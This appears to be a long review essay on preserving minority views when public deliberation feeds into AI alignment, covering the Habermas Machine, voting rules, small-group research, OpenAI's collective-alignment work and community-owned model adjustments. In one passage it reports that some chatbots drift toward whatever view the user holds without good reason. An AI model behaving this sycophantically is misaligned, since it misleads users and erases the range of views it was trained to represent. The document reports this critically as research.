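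The machine also gives everyone an equal vote. In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a letter to *Science*, Spang and Coeckelbergh argue that the machine should consider how much each person stands to gain or lose. Rankings do not capture this, just as comparisons did not in the Pell Grant example. The earlier system's agreement ratings would not either, because they measure how much a person agrees with a text, not how much the policy would affect them.

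### A veto for minorities of any size

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the voting rule, the Schulze method, which can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The minority weights that Tessler and colleagues report are only averages, so they don't rule this out in a particular group. The method's protection against near-duplicates can make the problem worse. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

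They propose a proportional veto instead. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than 70 per cent of the candidate statements. With five people and 16 statements, one person could block any of their three least favourite. A simple way to apply the rule is to pick voters at random and have each remove the remaining statement they like least, until one is left.

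Unlike group-aware consensus, this method does not require anyone to identify the opinion groups beforehand. It would give some protection to the forty people in the earlier example who were split between two groups of 500. But they make up only 4 per cent of the participants, so they could block a rule only if at least 96 per cent of the alternatives were ones that all forty preferred to it.

Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 voters from varied backgrounds, then tested several methods for choosing one of the voters' 100 statements. Each method saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers scored the chosen statement by how far any coalition exceeded the threshold for blocking it, so 0 means that no coalition could block it. On abortion, the Schulze method did worse (0.011) than a veto-based method (0.001), but much better than a random choice (0.061).

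The larger problem appeared when a language model wrote the statement itself and all the voters were conservative:

| Source of the statement on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based choice among existing statements | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Language model given the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Language model given descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
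| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

For conservative voters, a model that had read 20 of their statements did worse than picking a statement at random. This matters for enclave groups, whose shared views may be far from a model's usual output. However, the model was general-purpose and lacked the Habermas Machine's special training, and real conservatives might have judged its statements differently.

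### Successors since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments with human participants. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilds the Habermas Machine with a smaller open model, Gemma 2 9B. Increasing the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 brought no clear improvement. On one automatic measure, where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with 1 candidate and 15.55 with 50. The candidates may have been too similar for the simulated vote to make much difference, but no human participants judged these statements.

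Participants in the Habermas Machine have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. To reduce this work, another successor, *Habermolt* (2026), proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Flechtner's results give reason to doubt that this would preserve minority views. Across 1,980 runs with groups of five language models, the models' starting views were only about a third as varied as those of people in citizens' assemblies. When the groups received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people.

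In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the models profiles based on the views of real assembly members. The models' starting views then varied more than the human groups' did, but the index did not improve. The models came to agree more on the considerations, but their policy preferences barely converged. People's preferences had converged more than their views of the considerations.

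## When does group discussion bring out minority views, and when does it suppress them?

Members of a Habermas Machine group write alone, so nobody can interrupt them or see who raised an objection. When people talk directly, a dissenter can answer a bad argument at once but has to disagree with the others to their faces. Most of the evidence on how direct discussion affects dissenters comes from research on political discussion and small groups, not from chatbot studies.

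### Why dissenters give way

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew attention to group polarisation, the tendency of a group to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view most members started with. Suppose six people rate a chatbot's reply on a seven-point scale, where 1 is very inappropriate, and their average before discussion is 3. Group polarisation would move the average towards 2, further from the midpoint of 4. The members may well also agree with each other more than before.

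Sunstein gives two main reasons why discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they can offer also point that way. People also want the others to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they see where the group stands. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues asked about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Each group contained people from only one city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and differences within the groups shrank. Both changes appeared even in the answers people gave privately afterwards.

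Dissenters may also agree with a group outwardly without changing their minds, which psychologists call compliance. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but did so much less often if they could write their answer down privately or if one other person disagreed with the group. Private ratings can reveal compliance that doesn't show up in a transcript.

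### Who gets to speak

A group can also miss a view because the person who holds it says little. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied this in an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women. Each group had to choose the fairest way to share money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. About half the groups decided by majority rule, and the rest had to be unanimous. All voted by secret ballot. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure exactly how long everyone spoke.

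With equal participation, each person would speak for 20 per cent of the time. The table shows the average shares in mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

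Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men would speak for a little over three minutes of a 25-minute discussion, while each man would speak for about five and a half. When the group had to be unanimous, the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But unanimity also helped outnumbered men. A man alone with four women spoke for 29 per cent of the time under unanimity and 18 per cent under majority rule. Each woman's share under unanimity was 17 to 18 per cent, however many women were in the group.

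Speaking time affected how much authority people had. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were outnumbered, a woman was named most often in 25 per cent of the groups that had to be unanimous and 13 per cent of those that decided by majority. In majority-rule groups with only one woman, she was never named most often. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59 per cent of the combined effect of decision rule and gender mix on the gap in influence.

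In a further analysis, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that women who were outnumbered under majority rule received more negative than positive interruptions when they spoke. These women then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'.

The women spoke less whether or not most of the group shared their preference, which suggests they weren't quiet just because somebody else had already made their point. The results are limited by the small number of groups (six to ten of each kind), the lack of a moderator, and a sample made up entirely of non-Hispanic White Americans. The experiment also measured perceived influence rather than whose preferences won, so it does not show that the women's opinions were missing from the decisions. Finally, the women were outnumbered by gender, which is different from holding a minority opinion.

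### What happens in moderated discussions

Evidence from Deliberative Polls, where moderators lead the small-group discussions, is more encouraging. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 of these polls. They looked for three effects: members becoming more alike, the group's average moving towards the nearer extreme, and the average moving towards the views of socially advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. If anything, members tended slightly to become more alike, and groups more moderate.

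America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll that James Fishkin and colleagues held in 2019, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Supporters of the two main parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites later work by Fishkin's team as evidence that deliberation also reduces hostility between political opponents, and that the reduction lasts.

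Several features of these events probably help. The groups are mixed, so members can draw on arguments from both sides, and participants receive balanced briefing materials. They give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, and the group does not have to reach a decision, so a dissenter has less reason to give way. The Colorado groups, by contrast, were like-minded and had to try to reach a consensus. Because the two kinds of event differ in so many ways, it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

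These findings are compatible with those on speaking time, because Luskin and colleagues measured where opinions ended up, while Karpowitz and colleagues measured who spoke and who seemed influential. Privileged members can do most of the talking without moving the group's average opinion toward their own. Averages are also a poor measure of what happens to small minorities. If one person in a group of twelve gives up a view that nobody else holds, the average hardly moves, but that person's reason for holding the view may be the most useful preference data the discussion could have produced.

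### Enclave groups or mixed groups?

Some theorists want disadvantaged people to meet among themselves first, so that they can work out a position before they have to defend it. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond argued in 2009 that public forums should include such enclaves. In the forum they studied, participants learned about the issue and considered a range of views without falling into groupthink. A single case cannot show how often this would happen, but it does show that enclaves do not always polarise.

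The 2012 experiment also offers some support. Women in all-women groups spoke longer, on average, than women in mixed groups where women were the majority. The experiment detected no similar benefit for men in all-men groups. Karpowitz and colleagues therefore recommend single-gender groups if the aim is to maximize each woman's participation.

Mixed groups particularly disadvantage small communities. Suppose a developer recruits a cross-section of the public and divides it at random into groups of six. If a community makes up 3 per cent of the population, about 86 per cent of its participants will be the only member of that community in their group. They will have to explain the background to every point they make, and the others may take one person's opinion for the whole community's. Two members who disagree will probably never meet, so the developer may not find out that the community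 is divided.

An enclave removes these problems but can hide disagreement in other ways. People who share a history of exclusion may be reluctant to contradict one another in front of a researcher from a large company. Those who belong to two communities may find that the session addresses the concerns of only one. In a women's group, for instance, a point that matters mainly to Black women could still be a minority concern. Group polarisation is also a risk if the members already lean the same way. Bergman and colleagues used only single-community groups. They chose people by identity rather than opinion, which should reduce the risk of polarisation but does not remove it.

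Unlike an enclave, a mixed group can test whether a reason persuades people who do not share the experience behind it. A community's objection to a chatbot's wording may seem obvious to its members but puzzle outsiders. A developer needs to know whether outsiders will understand the objection before writing a rule that annotators from other backgrounds will apply.

The best design probably uses enclaves and mixed groups in sequence. Several enclaves from the same community would discuss the same replies separately, then send members in pairs or threes to mixed groups. If the enclaves reach different conclusions, the developer learns that there is no single community view to represent.

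### Rules and tools that change the result

A private rating after the discussion lets people who went along with the group out loud record their own view, but it doesn't bring out reasons that nobody voiced. The groups in the 2012 experiment voted by secret ballot, and some members still spoke much more than others. Asking participants to write down their reasons beforehand would help, because a moderator could then raise a point without naming the person who made it.

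However, anonymity is hard to maintain in a small group. If only one of six people has held an opinion, the others will guess whose it is. The private critiques in the Habermas Machine partly avoid this, because members see only a redrafted statement. But members can still tell from a concession in the new draft that somebody objected.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested an AI that could relay a junior member's messages and add its own counterarguments, which were meant to keep the relayed messages from standing out. In each of 24 groups, three "seniors" outnumbered a "junior" whom the instructions had steered towards a different option. The relay backfired, but when the AI only offered its own counterarguments, juniors' satisfaction with the process averaged 4.92, compared with 3.79 without AI. Juniors did not feel reliably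 more influential, though, and the groups' decisions still mostly followed the seniors. AI counterarguments may therefore make dissent more comfortable without making it more effective.

A human moderator can invite quiet members to speak, but Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators tend to focus on airing different views, not on equal speaking time or influence. The hidden profile task can test whether a moderator brings out what only one person knows. Each member receives different facts, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses this task with 138 groups of three choosing whom to hire. Some groups have an AI facilitator for the whole group, some have one for each individual, and some have none. The facilitator does not know the candidates' qualities, so it can't simply steer people to the right choice.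 Because the researchers hand out the facts, they know what each person could have contributed, which they can't know when people discuss their real opinions.

The decision rule affects the discussion before anyone votes. When a decision must be unanimous, the others have a reason to listen to the person who disagrees. But they also have a reason to wear that person down, and Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimity rule can pressure minorities to go along. A developer who only wants ratings and reasons can avoid the problem by not asking for a group decision.

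### Blocking a rule, being mentioned and getting what you need

Studies often say that a method protects or includes minorities, but this can mean three different things. The differences are easiest to see with the Second Life Project, the former prisoners who wanted a chatbot to take into account that parole therapists may report what clients say.

Suppose they take part in a much larger process with the general public. They might be able to block a proposed rule that the chatbot should always recommend a therapist. A unanimity requirement would let a single person do this, and group-aware consensus would let a large enough opinion group do it. The chatbot would then have no rule on the subject, and would probably go on recommending therapists by default.

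The final document might instead *mention* them, with a sentence such as "Some people have good reasons to be careful about whom they confide in." Members could recognise their concern in this, and the text would score higher on a measure of how well it represents them. But a model could follow that sentence without bringing up parole.

The need of people on parole is *acted on* only if the chatbot warns them that a therapist may have to report the conversation, and suggests a lawyer. This usually requires other people to accept a rule that does not benefit them. The power to block rules does not help people on parole get this one adopted, because everyone else can block it too.

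Evidence for one of these outcomes is little help in judging the others. Agreement rates in each group show who could have blocked a rule. The minority weight in the Habermas Machine's statements shows roughly where a statement falls between two sides. To find out whether a need has been acted on, someone has to ask the finished chatbot the relevant question and read the answer.

### What gets lost after the discussion

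A summary can leave out a view even when the discussion brought it out. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, measured this for summaries written by 18 language models. They collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions, on topics such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Another 4,500 people gave their opinion and then rated a summary on, among other things, how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

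The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models were worse at representing people who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI has changed people's lives. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the original five-point scale. That is noticeable, but it does not mean the summaries left minorities out altogether.

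Across all ten questions, the researchers used software to find opinions worded very differently from the rest. These scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with a difference of 0.001 for opinions picked at random. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so choosing a different model would not have solved the problem.

These numbers warrant caution. The scoring model's ratings correlate with people's at only about 0.48, although the general-purpose language models tested as judges did far worse. A scorer that compares texts may also mark down an opinion for unusual wording alone, even when it is not a minority opinion. Some gap is also expected when a short summary gives each view space in proportion to its support. Finally, the participants wrote alone and did not deliberate. A summary of a real discussion could lose more, because a dissenter who spoke for three minutes leaves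 less text to summarise.

In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues also warn that summaries depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions, but their own test does not support this. They compared how well two models' summaries represented opinions at different places in the list and found no consistent pattern. It is therefore unlikely that a model simply favours whatever comes first, though shuffling the list might still produce a different summary.

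One remedy is to select people's own statements instead of summarising them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several ways of doing this, using American opinions about protest. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the selected statements. On the two most divisive questions, picking the most popular statements left at least as many people unrepresented as picking at random, which makes sense because the most popular statements often appeal to the same people. Picking statements with support across political groups did better. Rules based on proportional representation did best when only a few statements could be chosen.

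The basic guarantee behind those rules is called justified representation. If n people choose k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of something on the final list. With 300 people and five statements, a group needs 60 members to qualify, and 59 of them could still approve of nothing on the list. A community of nine people, or 3 per cent, would qualify only if the list had at least 34 statements. The results also come from existing data in which a model had filled in many of the votes, so they do not show how participants would react to the selected statements.

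In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) still used a language model to write the summary, but not to decide what went into it. They worked with film reviews. A language model first recorded whether each critic liked or disliked features such as the plot and the acting. A formula then found the overall verdict closest to the critics' views taken together, and a language model put that verdict into words. Some strong models handled disagreement well without the separate formula step, but others did not. With it, all the models tested did well.

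Whether this would help a minority depends on the formula. Suppose seven critics like the plot and three dislike it. If the formula picks the verdict that contradicts the fewest critics, the verdict will be that the plot is good, because that contradicts three critics instead of seven. The separate step has the advantage of making the choice visible, but the developer still has to choose a formula that keeps the split.

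Even a view that reaches the trained model can be lost in conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model may express many views across its users but only the user's own view in any one chat. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards the user's view and rarely gave good reasons for the shift. A chatbot could, for example, follow the Latina/o/x groups' rule against the term "illegal aliens" until a user insisted on using the term.

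### What a study should record

To find out where a minority view was lost, researchers have to trace it from one stage to the next. The simplest way is to number every objection when it first appears and keep that number with whatever the objection turns into.

| Stage | What to record | Sign of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | Each person's private rating and reason | A written reason never comes up in the discussion |
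| During the discussion | Speaking time, interruptions and who raised each point | The people who hold a view barely speak |
| After the discussion | Private ratings and remaining objections, at once and some weeks later | People reject in private what they accepted aloud |
| Writing rules or a summary | The remarks behind each rule, and the share of people who approve of nothing in the text | An objection leads to no rule and no recorded dissent |
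| Making training data | How many prompts each rule applies to and how many comparisons it decides | A rule never changes which answer wins |
| Testing the model | Answers to prompts that raise the objection, including after the user pushes back | The people who objected see no improvement |

The last test needs to compare the model with a version trained without the minority's input, since that version might already give the answer the minority wanted. The people who raised the objection should judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

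Researchers should also keep real votes separate from estimated ones. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that a fair picture of a large deliberation always has to be computed from incomplete information. Software that fills in missing votes infers them from patterns in the votes it has. If members of a small community usually vote like their neighbours but differ on one rule, the software could easily fill in agreement where they would have objected.

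Records that give each objection a number, a date and a speaking time could identify who made it in a group of six from a small community, perhaps to neighbours or relatives who disagree. To protect participants, researchers could have someone outside the project hold the key linking objections to people, and publish only how many objections remained after each stage.

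## Who chooses the communities, and who decides what happens to their input?

Even if a minority's objection makes it through the discussion, the summary and the drafting of rules, the developer can still decline to act on it. Whether that is fair depends on why the developer asked for people's input. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who supply preference data. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, give evidence about something the developer doesn't know, or hold some authority to decide how the model should behave.

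### Three reasons to ask people

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. If the aim is to reproduce the developer's judgment, an annotator who disagrees has made a mistake, and the developer can freely overrule them.

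Evidence can concern facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or opinions, such as whether a community finds a word offensive. For facts, a developer should look for people who know the subject. Their knowledge may come from experience, as it did in the Second Life Project. People in a particular situation are sometimes the only ones who can foresee how an answer would harm them, and a few of them can establish the danger even if they are a small share of the population. For opinions, the developer needs a representative sample or people who know the community's views well.

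When participants have authority, their decision counts even if it is wrong. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the developer because its members represent the public. Such authority requires a random or representative group, and probably also a developer that has agreed to be bound. The group's discretion still has limits. For example, it can decide what counts as harmful, but only within a reasonable meaning of the word.

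Coyne says little about group discussion, but each role implies a different use for it. People who give evidence about facts can pool what they know, though they should record their own judgments first, or the whole group may repeat one person's mistake. Discussion is a problem for evidence about current opinion, because it changes the opinions the developer wants to measure. Texans who have spent a weekend discussing electricity, for example, no longer represent Texans who stayed at home. The case for discussion is much stronger when people have authority, since those who decide on behalf of others ought to hear from the people the decision affects.

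| Role | Whom to recruit | Is discussion useful? | May the developer overrule the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Mainly with the developer, to clarify instructions | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Yes, after private judgments | Only with better evidence |
| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Only if the developer wants considered opinions | Only with better evidence of what people think |
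| Authority | A random or representative group | Yes | No, within limits agreed beforehand |

By these standards, the 44 participants in the study by Bergman and colleagues gave evidence, since they were too few to decide for their communities, let alone for everyone who uses a chatbot. The thousand participants in the study by Huang and colleagues had a better claim to authority because they roughly matched the US population, but no developer had agreed to be bound by their input.

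This kind of authority offers little to a small community, because a group that mirrors the public gives a community that makes up 3 per cent of the population about 3 per cent of the seats, even on questions that affect hardly anyone else. Coyne mentions, but does not develop, the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to get a representative. Spang and Coeckelbergh's point about unequal stakes would support that view.

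Coyne advises choosing the role of public input question by question. The developer can decide the chatbot's tone because the chatbot is its product. Whether a word is offensive calls for evidence of community standards. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority, because people reasonably disagree and the answer affects everyone. Coyne also warns developers against claiming to defer to the public while keeping control, because this makes them look less responsible for harm than they are.

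### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All the participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

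Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

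It is hard to say how much of the 80 per cent reflects support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The model might therefore have predicted which answers people like without relying much on the text. Having it rank the answers again without the Model Spec would help test this. An average can also hide a minority who disagree more often. If four fifths of participants agreed 90 per cent of the time and the rest only 40 per cent, the average would still be 80 per cent.

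OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not confirm that the wording matched what they meant.

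Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording makes clear that this means content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.
- **Refused:** Many participants wanted the chatbot to write more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI said no because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
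- **Deferred:** A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this, but wanted more research and product work on safeguards first.

The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while the one it refused would have loosened a restriction. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules. In Coyne's terms, it treated the participants as a source of evidence and kept the authority for itself. It was fairly open about this, although it began its post by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

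OpenAI's reasons for refusing also support the case for deliberation. It points out that participants judged individual answers without necessarily considering wider effects, such as what happens when a campaign can send a different message to every voter. It concludes that larger changes need "more deliberation and expert input", and that future methods should give people more context and time to deliberate. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll could have raised the risk of such campaigns before participants gave their final views. OpenAI would not have needed to overrule participants who then changed their minds, and if they still wanted tailored content, it would at least have known that they had considered its main objection.

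### What happened to the criteria people wrote

Participants in the survey also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so if one person added a criterion that everyone else would have supported, the data contain only that person's rating. Even letting participants vote on one another's statements, as in Polis, would have avoided this.

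The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the chatbot should give Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and another is that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version leaves out both but keeps a criterion on gender equality and one in favor of simple analogies. The survey drew on a broad mix of people rather than people who know rural Senegal, and Senegalese participants might have chosen differently.

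The full version gives a single participant quite a lot of influence. If an answer meets a criterion, its score changes by:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Ratings run from −10 to 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 points, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because that average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. In the core version, a criterion can lose this influence when it conflicts with a more popular one. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects dominant perspectives.

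They tested both versions against 982 people's rankings of new answers to 140 of the prompts. The full version matched the group's combined ranking on 75 per cent of pairs of answers and the core version on 76 per cent. They suggest that the core version preserves most of the information in the full one. However, a combined ranking averages out minority preferences, so matching it does not show that the core version preserves them. A better test would measure how well each version predicts the choices of people who disagree with the majority.

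### Did deliberation shape the documents of 2026?

It is unclear whether deliberated input shaped either Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 or OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026. According to Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Anthropic adopted only one of the principles from Huang and colleagues' public process in its later models. The survey that led OpenAI to change its Model Spec in 2025 involved no discussion, so any of those changes that remain in the current document are evidence of public input but not of deliberation.

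OpenAI's staff control changes to its Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Changes can come from public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since the first version.

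The October revision organises the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the document and sets its boundaries, and that developers and users direct the model within them. The revision also adds a default that models should follow relevant social norms. Communities could contribute here, because somebody has to say what the norms are in a given setting and whether the people there agree on them.

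### Is participation extractive?

Peter and Devlin borrow the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive but use people as cheap or free labour and give them no real influence. They also cite Young and colleagues, who argue that public participation gives large companies political legitimacy while the companies keep control of their models. Even a fairly paid participant may therefore have no say in how the company uses the results.

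Working conditions can also distort the data. Annotators who depend on a client for work tend to give the answers they think the client expects, so a company can recruit people from a marginalised group and still learn little about what they think. Peter and Devlin consider the study by Bergman and colleagues better on working conditions, since participants were apparently well paid and had room to debate. But they still class it as consultation, because participants could not influence the final model. They also object that the study's rules are meant to apply everywhere. A rule against pretending to know the user, for example, may suit some uses of a chatbot but not others.

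A developer could reply that consultation is useful even when it transfers no power. If people on parole explain why confiding in a therapist may be risky, the model can use that to give answers that better protect others on parole, regardless of who owns it. Peter and Devlin accept that datasets such as PRISM are valuable, but they object to treating inclusion as a substitute for control, because a company that invites people to take part can also stop listening to them.

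### Giving communities their own models

Peter and Devlin propose to decentralise alignment, so that the communities concerned decide how a model should behave in a particular use. They build on a suggestion by Varshney that relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a large table of the model's weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

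adjusted weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Each community could train and keep its own small set of adjustments and apply them to a shared model.

Peter and Devlin give the example of a video game whose characters speak using a language model. A community would train adjustments to the model for the characters who represent it, license those adjustments to the studio, and withdraw the licence if it disliked the story. They compare this to the Māori community's licensing of data about itself. People who disagreed with their community's version could make their own, as would a group of "bankers for Bitcoin" who split from the other bankers.

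They don't recommend this for every use. For a chatbot that advises voters, they prefer central oversight by a democratic institution, with political parties, citizens and independent monitors taking part. If each party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only views they already held. They think the chatbot should instead present a range of reasonable positions.

Even in the game, the community's control would be limited. Unless the community runs the model itself, the studio will have a copy of the adjustments, and the community will need a contract and the money to enforce it if it wants to withdraw permission. The adjustments are also made to a model that somebody else trained, and they may not remove its biases. Owning a model is also of little use if nobody needs it, and the groups in the Community Models project hardly used the chatbots they had designed.

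### The case for keeping control with the developer

A community's norms can harm its own members. For example, a community's leaders might decide that a chatbot should advise women to stay with violent husbands. Supporters of decentralisation can reply that developers' norms are also local, since models mostly reflect the norms of rich Western societies, and that dissenters can form their own group. But a woman in danger may not know that another version exists or be able to switch to it. A minimum standard that no community can remove would protect her better. Separate discussions among women in the community could also show that the norm is contested before anyone trains a model on it.

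Some limits protect people outside the community, because the community cannot consent to risks on their behalf. The Model Spec already separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI says the hard rules mostly prohibit acts such as contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm. Communities could have wide control over the defaults without changing the hard rules. Varshney objects, as Peter and Devlin report, that such customisation keeps everyone within the company's moral framework. The dispute is then largely about who decides which rules are hard. Few people would object to a ban on helping someone build a bomb, but OpenAI's refusal of tailored political content is much more debatable. Safety review need not override communities often, and in the study by Bergman and colleagues it left the published rules unchanged.

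Cost is a bigger obstacle for communities than for large companies. Bergman and colleagues paid $150 per person, so discussions among 1,000 people would cost $150,000 at that rate, before moderators and interpreters. A leading developer can afford that, but many communities lack the money, time or expertise to train even a small set of adjustments. Peter and Devlin suggest that universities or public funds could provide the tools. Reading what people wrote is also slow, and OpenAI expects its researcher-led method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

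It may also be unclear who speaks for a community. A developer that picks an organisation to represent a community takes a side in any dispute within that community. Using a single model for each community can reduce a varied group to a stereotype. Peter and Devlin warn against trying to represent older working-class people by combining adjustments for "elderly" and "working class", because this could become an excuse for not asking them. Letting subgroups split off works for game characters but not for a shared service such as a hospital's chatbot, which needs one policy on many questions. For such a service, drawing participants by lot from the community and publishing their disagreements would be fairer than relying on the community's best-known organisation.

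Finally, someone has to be responsible for a product that everyone uses. Coyne observes that responsibility is clearest when annotators only extend the developer's judgment. If a representative group decides and the result harms someone, the developer may blame the group, whose members cannot repair the damage. But governments delegate decisions to independent agencies without giving up all responsibility for them, and a developer could do the same. Before the first session, it could publish which questions the participants will decide, which they will only advise on, and which limits it will not change. It could also remain liable for what the model does, give reasons for any refusal, and let participants check the final wording.
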